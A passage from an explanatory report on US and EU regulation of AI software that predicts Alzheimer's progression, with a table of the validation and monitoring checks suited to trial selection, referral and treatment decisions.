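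The January 2026 revision loosened the policy somewhat. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions (ArentFox Schiff, *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that the leniency extends to certain prediction software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulation. An exempt tool may therefore reach a clinic without any independent review.

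US law also lets a company get approval in advance for planned changes to its model. The company has to specify the changes, how it will test them and what risks they bring. It can then release an updated version without a new application, so a clinic should ask the company to tell it before each update.

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, and an independent body must assess most of it before it can carry the CE mark. TRACE4AD, which uses MRI and cognitive tests, has the mark. *AI-based staging, causal hypothesis and progression of subjects at risk* (Aresta, Nemni and colleagues, 2025) reports that it predicted Alzheimer's dementia within two years with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82% in 341 people. The study used data from ADNI and Italian centres, and one of the researchers works for the manufacturer. The CE mark shows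 that a product meets EU rules, which do not require a randomised trial showing that patients benefit.

The EU's AI Act adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things, for high-risk systems, including medical devices that need an independent assessment. An amendment postponed these duties to August 2028 for medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, a European clinic cannot count on the Act to have made a developer carry out any of these checks.

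### Which checks each use needs

The more harm a wrong prediction can do, the stronger the evidence for using it should be. The harm is usually smallest in a drug trial and largest in a treatment decision, so only treatment decisions always need evidence that patients do better when doctors use the predictions. The numbers below are minimums based on the rules of thumb for sample size.

| Check | Choosing trial participants | Referral | Treatment decisions |
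|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of published studies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| External validation | One cohort similar to the trial's candidates, with 100 converters | Two cohorts, with 100 converters in each | Two cohorts of patients eligible for the drug, with 200 converters in each |
| Calibration | Conversion rate in the selected group | Risks near the referral thresholds | Risks across the whole range |
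| Silent local test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subgroups | Compare people accepted and rejected | Compare missed converters and false alarms | The same, and compare APOE groups |
| Missing inputs and flagged cases | Set rules before enrolment | Confirm that flagged predictions are wrong more often | The same, with a specialist reviewing every flagged case |
| Study of doctors using the tool | No, if a fixed rule selects participants | Yes, with 100 converters | Yes, with 200 converters |
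| Randomised trial of using the predictions | No | Only if a low risk would lead to discharge or the further test is dangerous | Yes |
| Monitoring | Conversion rate during the trial, without revealing who has the drug | Inputs every quarter, outcomes every year | The same, with a record of all treatment |
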